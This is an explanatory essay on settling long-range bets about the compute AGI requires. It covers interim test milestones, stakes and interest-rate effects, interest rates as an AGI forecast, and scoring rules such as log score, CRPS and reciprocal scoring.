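Since the bet could take until 2040, Anna and Ben also need questions they can settle sooner. Each should have two parts, one for any hardware and one for the small machine. If nothing passes on any hardware, the software is probably missing. Ben gets much support only if there is a pass on a large machine followed by failures on the small one.

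| End of | Test | Small machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Complete half of a new set of computer tasks that take skilled people 16 hours | The PC |
| 2032 | Learn an invented job from a month of instruction and feedback, then do it as well as the median person with the same training | The server |
| 2040 | Pass the exam in the bet | The PC and the server |

The best AI models had already reached 16-hour tasks by September 2026, so the 2028 question is whether a PC can run a model that does the same. If models on gaming cards still trail the best by 6 to 12 months, one should pass in 2027. The time limit matters, though, because a dense model that fills the card's 24 gigabytes can write only about 42 tokens a second for one user, or 2.4 million in 16 hours. Some systems may need more than that to finish a task.

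A pass would show that well-defined work lasting a couple of days doesn't require a data centre. It wouldn't show that a PC can run an AGI, and Ben could accept the result without changing his mind. A failure might mean that small machines fall behind as tasks get longer, but the card could also have had too little memory rather than too little arithmetic speed. The judges could check this by repeating the test on a card with similar speed and more memory.

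Before betting, Anna and Ben should each write down how likely they think a pass is. If Anna says 90% and Ben says 60%, someone who trusted them equally beforehand should favour Anna by 60 to 40 after a pass and Ben by 80 to 20 after a failure. If they both say 90%, the result won't favour either of them, so they should choose longer tasks.

The 2032 test covers learning an unfamiliar job over weeks, which language models may never manage. A pass on the server would be strong evidence against Ben's figure, because he would have to argue that the rest of AGI takes at least ten times as much compute as this kind of learning. It wouldn't show that Anna's PC is enough, or that the system could do original science. If a system passed in a data centre and repeated attempts to fit it on the server failed, Ben would have some evidence, though only about the methods of 2032. The test would be more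 informative if the judges also recorded the smallest machine that passed.

The bet will be over by the end of 2040. If Anna wins, a machine of about 1.7e14 FLOP/s is enough for the work in the exam. The true minimum could be much lower, and the system on the PC may have needed a training run that cost billions of dollars. If Ben wins, people will have tried for three years and failed to fit the system on eight H100s. AGI might then need 1e16, 1e17 or 1e19 FLOP/s with the methods of the time, and someone could still find a better method in 2041. The bet is void if no system passes the exam on any hardware by the end of 2037. Ben couldn't count that as support for 1e17, because it would also happen if nobody had found the right method.

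## Odds, stakes and scoring over long waits

A bet needs a price as well as rules. On Haiku's question about training an AGI for $100,000 before 2040, Metaculus users once gave a 5% chance and Manifold traders 54%. Suppose Ben thinks the chance is 5% and Anna thinks it is 54%. Anna pays Ben $30, and he promises to pay her $100 if such an AGI is trained before 2040.

| | AGI in time | No AGI in time | Expected gain, by their own probability |
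|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (54%) | +$70 | −$30 | 0.54 × 70 − 0.46 × 30 = $24 |
| Ben (5%) | −$70 | +$30 | 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 70 = $25 |

At any price between $5 and $54, both of them expect to gain. Their expected gains add up to $49, but whatever one wins the other loses, so at least one of them has the probability wrong.

At the agreed price of $30, the break-even probability is 30%, so the bet shows only that Anna's estimate is higher and Ben's is lower. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 that US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the odds as 4:1 and the implied probability as 20%, but MacAskill might think the probability is 25% or 80%. The size of a stake can reveal a little more. Andrew Ho, on the other side, is risking $200,000 to win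 $50,000. If he thought the chance was 19%, he would expect to make only $2,500, so he presumably thinks it is a good deal lower.

### Thirteen years in a drawer

So far Anna and Ben have ignored the wait. Suppose they make the bet in December 2026 and give a friend $100 in cash, $30 from Anna and $70 from Ben, to keep in a drawer until January 2040. At 5% interest, the $100 would have grown to about $189 by then.

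That is enough to prevent the bet. Anna expects $54 in 2040, which is worth $28.50 today, so she shouldn't put in more than that. Ben expects $95, worth about $50 today. Together they would put in less than $79 toward a $100 prize, so no split of the stakes would suit both, even though they disagree by 49 percentage points. If the stakes earn no interest, the two bettors' confidence in winning has to total at least 189%, but Anna's and Ben's totals 149%. Two people who were each 95% sure of winning would barely meet the requirement.

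The same arithmetic distorts prices on any long-dated market that holds traders' money without paying interest. Suppose a yes is priced at 10 cents and a trader knows the answer is no. She can put up $90 and collect $100 in 2040, a return of 0.8% a year. She would do better with a savings account, so she leaves the price where it is. If she could earn 5% a year elsewhere, she wouldn't bet on no unless a yes was priced at 47 cents or more. She could hope to sell her position early, but then she would be betting on what other traders will think. A price of 10% on an unlikely event in 2040 may therefore mean only that traders who know better don't want to tie up their money for that long.

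One remedy is to keep the stakes in something that earns a return. Another is not to lock them up at all. MacAskill and the others use no escrow. They indexed the amounts to consumer prices and rely on each other's reputations, which seems reasonable for well-known people but would be harder for strangers. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes an even longer bet, which Karnofsky wins if AI has made the world economy dramatically better or worse by the end of 2044. Without indexing, the $5,000 he would receive then is worth about $2,100 in December 2026 at 5% interest.

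Even with interest, people who bet on AGI tend to win in the worlds where winning is worth least, because AGI could kill everyone before they collect or make everyone so rich that another $100 hardly matters. If a dollar were worth half as much to MacAskill after an economic explosion, 4:1 odds would effectively be 2:1 for him, and his break-even probability would rise from 20% to 33%. (His winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might still have a use for them.) People who expect AGI should therefore demand longer odds than their probabilities alone would justify, and the odds they accept will make them look less confident than they are.

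### Paying the pessimist first

Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got around this by having Caplan pay first. Caplan (2017) announced their bet after sending Yudkowsky $100. If AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. If it has, Yudkowsky will have had the use of the $100 beforehand. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth on that date.

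Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of 5.5% a year above inflation. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan says he thinks of the wager mainly as a bet that interest rates after inflation will stay below that. If he could earn 2% elsewhere, his $100 would become $129, so he comes out ahead on average if he puts the chance of doom below 35%.

Yudkowsky's side of the bet is much harder to interpret. A bank loan at 3% above inflation would leave him owing $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and he wouldn't have to repay either debt if the world ended. If he could get such a loan, it would be a better deal than the bet whatever he thought the chance of doom was. He seems to have had other reasons for betting. His terms required Caplan to say that Yudkowsky would strongly prefer the world not to end, and was trying to use Caplan's unbroken record of winning bets to help prevent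 that.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, due on the same date. With less than four years to go, Colbourn is in effect borrowing at about 19% a year or more after inflation. Caplan adds that he has never met anyone who expected AI to kill us all and was borrowing heavily to enjoy the time left.

Paying first also makes Anna and Ben's bet workable, because no money sits idle. Ben gives Anna $100 now, and she repays a larger sum in 2040 if there has been no cheap AGI. Ben's $100 would have grown to $189 in savings by then, and he sees a 95% chance of repayment, so he needs at least $199. Anna sees a 46% chance of having to repay, so she can promise up to $411. At $300, both expect to gain. A bank loan wouldn't give Anna the same deal, since she would still owe the bank if AGI arrived and the world carried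 on. Ben does have to trust Anna to have $300 in thirteen years.

### Interest rates as a forecast

If enough people behaved as Caplan thinks doomsayers should, interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned this into an argument about when AGI will arrive. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should make borrowers keener and lenders scarcer, which pushes up the real interest rate. The standard formula is:

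**r = ρ + σg**

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. The discount rate ρ measures how much people prefer to have things now rather than later, partly because they might die, and σ measures how strongly they want to keep their consumption even over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%.

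Because investors are uncertain, Chow and his co-authors also ran the model with probabilities. They assumed that transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043, close to Cotra's 2022 forecast | about 3 points |
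| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Real rates in their data had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely to come soon, or investors were wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting against government bonds. If rates rose by three percentage points, a bond fund with a 20-year duration would lose roughly 60% of its value. Paul Christiano has said publicly that he was betting against 30-year bonds.

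One reply is that this bet has the same problem as Anna's. An investor who expects AGI soon would tie up her money until it no longer mattered, so she might spend more instead, and one person's spending doesn't move the bond market. Chow and colleagues answer that this objection holds only if AI takes over too suddenly for prices to adjust, and that borrowing pays off even then, because the investor can use the money first, as Yudkowsky did. But people can borrow only so much, and lenders want collateral.

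Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that "economic growth" isn't really one thing. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, they may still value an extra dollar highly when they are rich, and so keep saving. A comment on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* concedes, rightly I think, that new goods have historically weakened the link between getting richer and valuing an extra dollar less, but haven't broken it.

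The sharpest disagreement is about who gains. Chow and his co-authors argue that even if only a small elite gets rich, its wealth gives it most of the influence over interest rates. The economist Caleb Maresca reaches the opposite result in a model where the people who buy safe bonds don't profit from AI. Growth in that model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In an earlier model of his, rates rose as high as 16%, and Blockworks quotes him as saying the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

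The evidence doesn't settle which way long-term interest rates would move either. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) used inflation-linked bonds and surveys from 89 countries and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term rates in ordinary times. But nobody has seen growth of 30%. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US bond yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was statistically significant only for the 17 releases around which the Metaculus date for AGI moved earlier.

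On the simple formula, good news about AI should have raised yields. That kind of model can explain the fall only if each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, this adds up to a surprisingly large change. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations, such as rich households saving their gains from AI or faster growth making government debt safer, but can't decide between them. The choice of releases also matters. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields moved in opposite directions after releases of open and closed models.

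Company spending suggests higher expectations. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and are forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending. Yet in March 2026, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still explaining why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

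Low interest rates are some evidence that investors don't expect an imminent explosion in growth that benefits everyone. They are much weaker evidence about AGI, which might enrich only a few people or change the economy slowly, and they are no evidence of how many FLOP AGI needs.

### Scoring without money

Forecasters can avoid the problems of money by competing for points. A good scoring rule gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. One such rule, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If a low-compute AGI appears before 2040, Anna's 54% scores −0.62 and Ben's 5% scores −3.00. If it doesn't, Anna scores −0.78 and Ben −0.05. Anna can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If she believes 54% but reports 90%, her expected score drops from −0.69 to −1.12.

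For a quantity such as running compute, the logarithmic score uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole curve instead:

**CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − S(x))² dx**

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a value of x or less, and S(x) jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. A lower score is better. If x is the base-10 logarithm of the FLOP/s, the score is in orders of magnitude. If a forecaster names a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the true value.

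Suppose Anna's forecast is a bell curve centred on 1e14 FLOP/s with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and Ben's is centred on 1e17 FLOP/s with a standard deviation of two.

| True requirement, FLOP/s | Anna's log score | Ben's log score | Anna's CRPS | Ben's CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 | −0.92 | −2.74 | 0.23 | 1.99 |
| 1e16 | −2.92 | −1.74 | 1.45 | 0.66 |
| 1e19 | −13.42 | −2.11 | 4.44 | 1.20 |

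The gap between two log scores shows how far to shift one's trust. At 1e16 the gap is 1.18, so someone who trusted Anna and Ben equally should now favour Ben by about 3.3 to one. At 1e19 the odds are about 80,000 to one, because Anna gave almost no probability to such a high value. Those odds are fair if she meant her forecast's tail to be that thin, but many people draw tails carelessly. CRPS penalises her for being five orders of magnitude out, but does not add an extreme penalty for the thin tail, so it is safer for ranking casual forecasters.

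The logarithmic scale matters more than the choice between the two rules. If the answer is 1e16 FLOP/s, a guess of 1e17 is off by a factor of ten and a guess of 1e14 by a factor of a hundred. But in plain FLOP/s the lower guess is about nine times closer, so scoring on that scale would reward people for guessing low.

### When no answer may ever come

None of these scores helps if nobody ever finds out how much compute AGI needs. Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing answer with other people's forecasts. Two groups work separately, and each forecaster earns points for predicting the other group's median. If the groups can't communicate, the most obvious way to predict that median is to rely on the evidence both groups share.

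Ezra Karger and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2021, tested it on questions that did have answers. Forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcomes. That is encouraging, but ordinary evidence was available on those questions, and it may not be for the compute needed for AGI.

Reciprocal scoring can reward participants for hiding a better forecast. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Suppose a participant privately believed the chance was 40%. Scoring against the superforecasters' figure would have given an expected log score of −0.52 for reporting 40% and a better score, −0.11, for reporting 2.3%. An AI did win gold, and scoring against that outcome would have given the 40% forecast −0.92 and the 2.3% forecast −3.77.

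Self-resolving markets use later forecasts as the answer. In a design that Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen published in 2023, people forecast one after another, and the market may close at random after each forecast. Most participants earn points according to how well they predicted the final forecast, while the last few get a flat fee. The final forecast should contain the most information because the person making it has seen all the others. The paper supports its claim that the design encourages honesty with a mathematical proof rather than an experiment. The proof assumes that participants bring different pieces of evidence and reason well about each other's. If they all expect the market to settle on 1e16 because Metaculus once gave that figure, the market will reward them for forecasting 1e16.

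Conditional questions tie the distant answer to something people can check. Anna might give a 60% chance that a gaming PC is enough for AGI if a PC passes the 2028 test of 16-hour tasks, and 20% if it doesn't. If she gives the pass a 90% chance, her overall probability has to be 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%, or 56%. A pass would raise her estimate by only four points and a failure would lower it by 36, so she knows in advance that she would learn much more from a failure. Writing these numbers down also makes it harder for her to explain away a failure.

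Some evidence suggests that asking people what would change their minds produces better questions. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find events that would shift their views on human extinction from AI. On average, the resulting questions about events by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. But that figure is based on conditional forecasts from eight superforecasters, so it measures how much they expected to change their minds, and they could still change them in the wrong direction.
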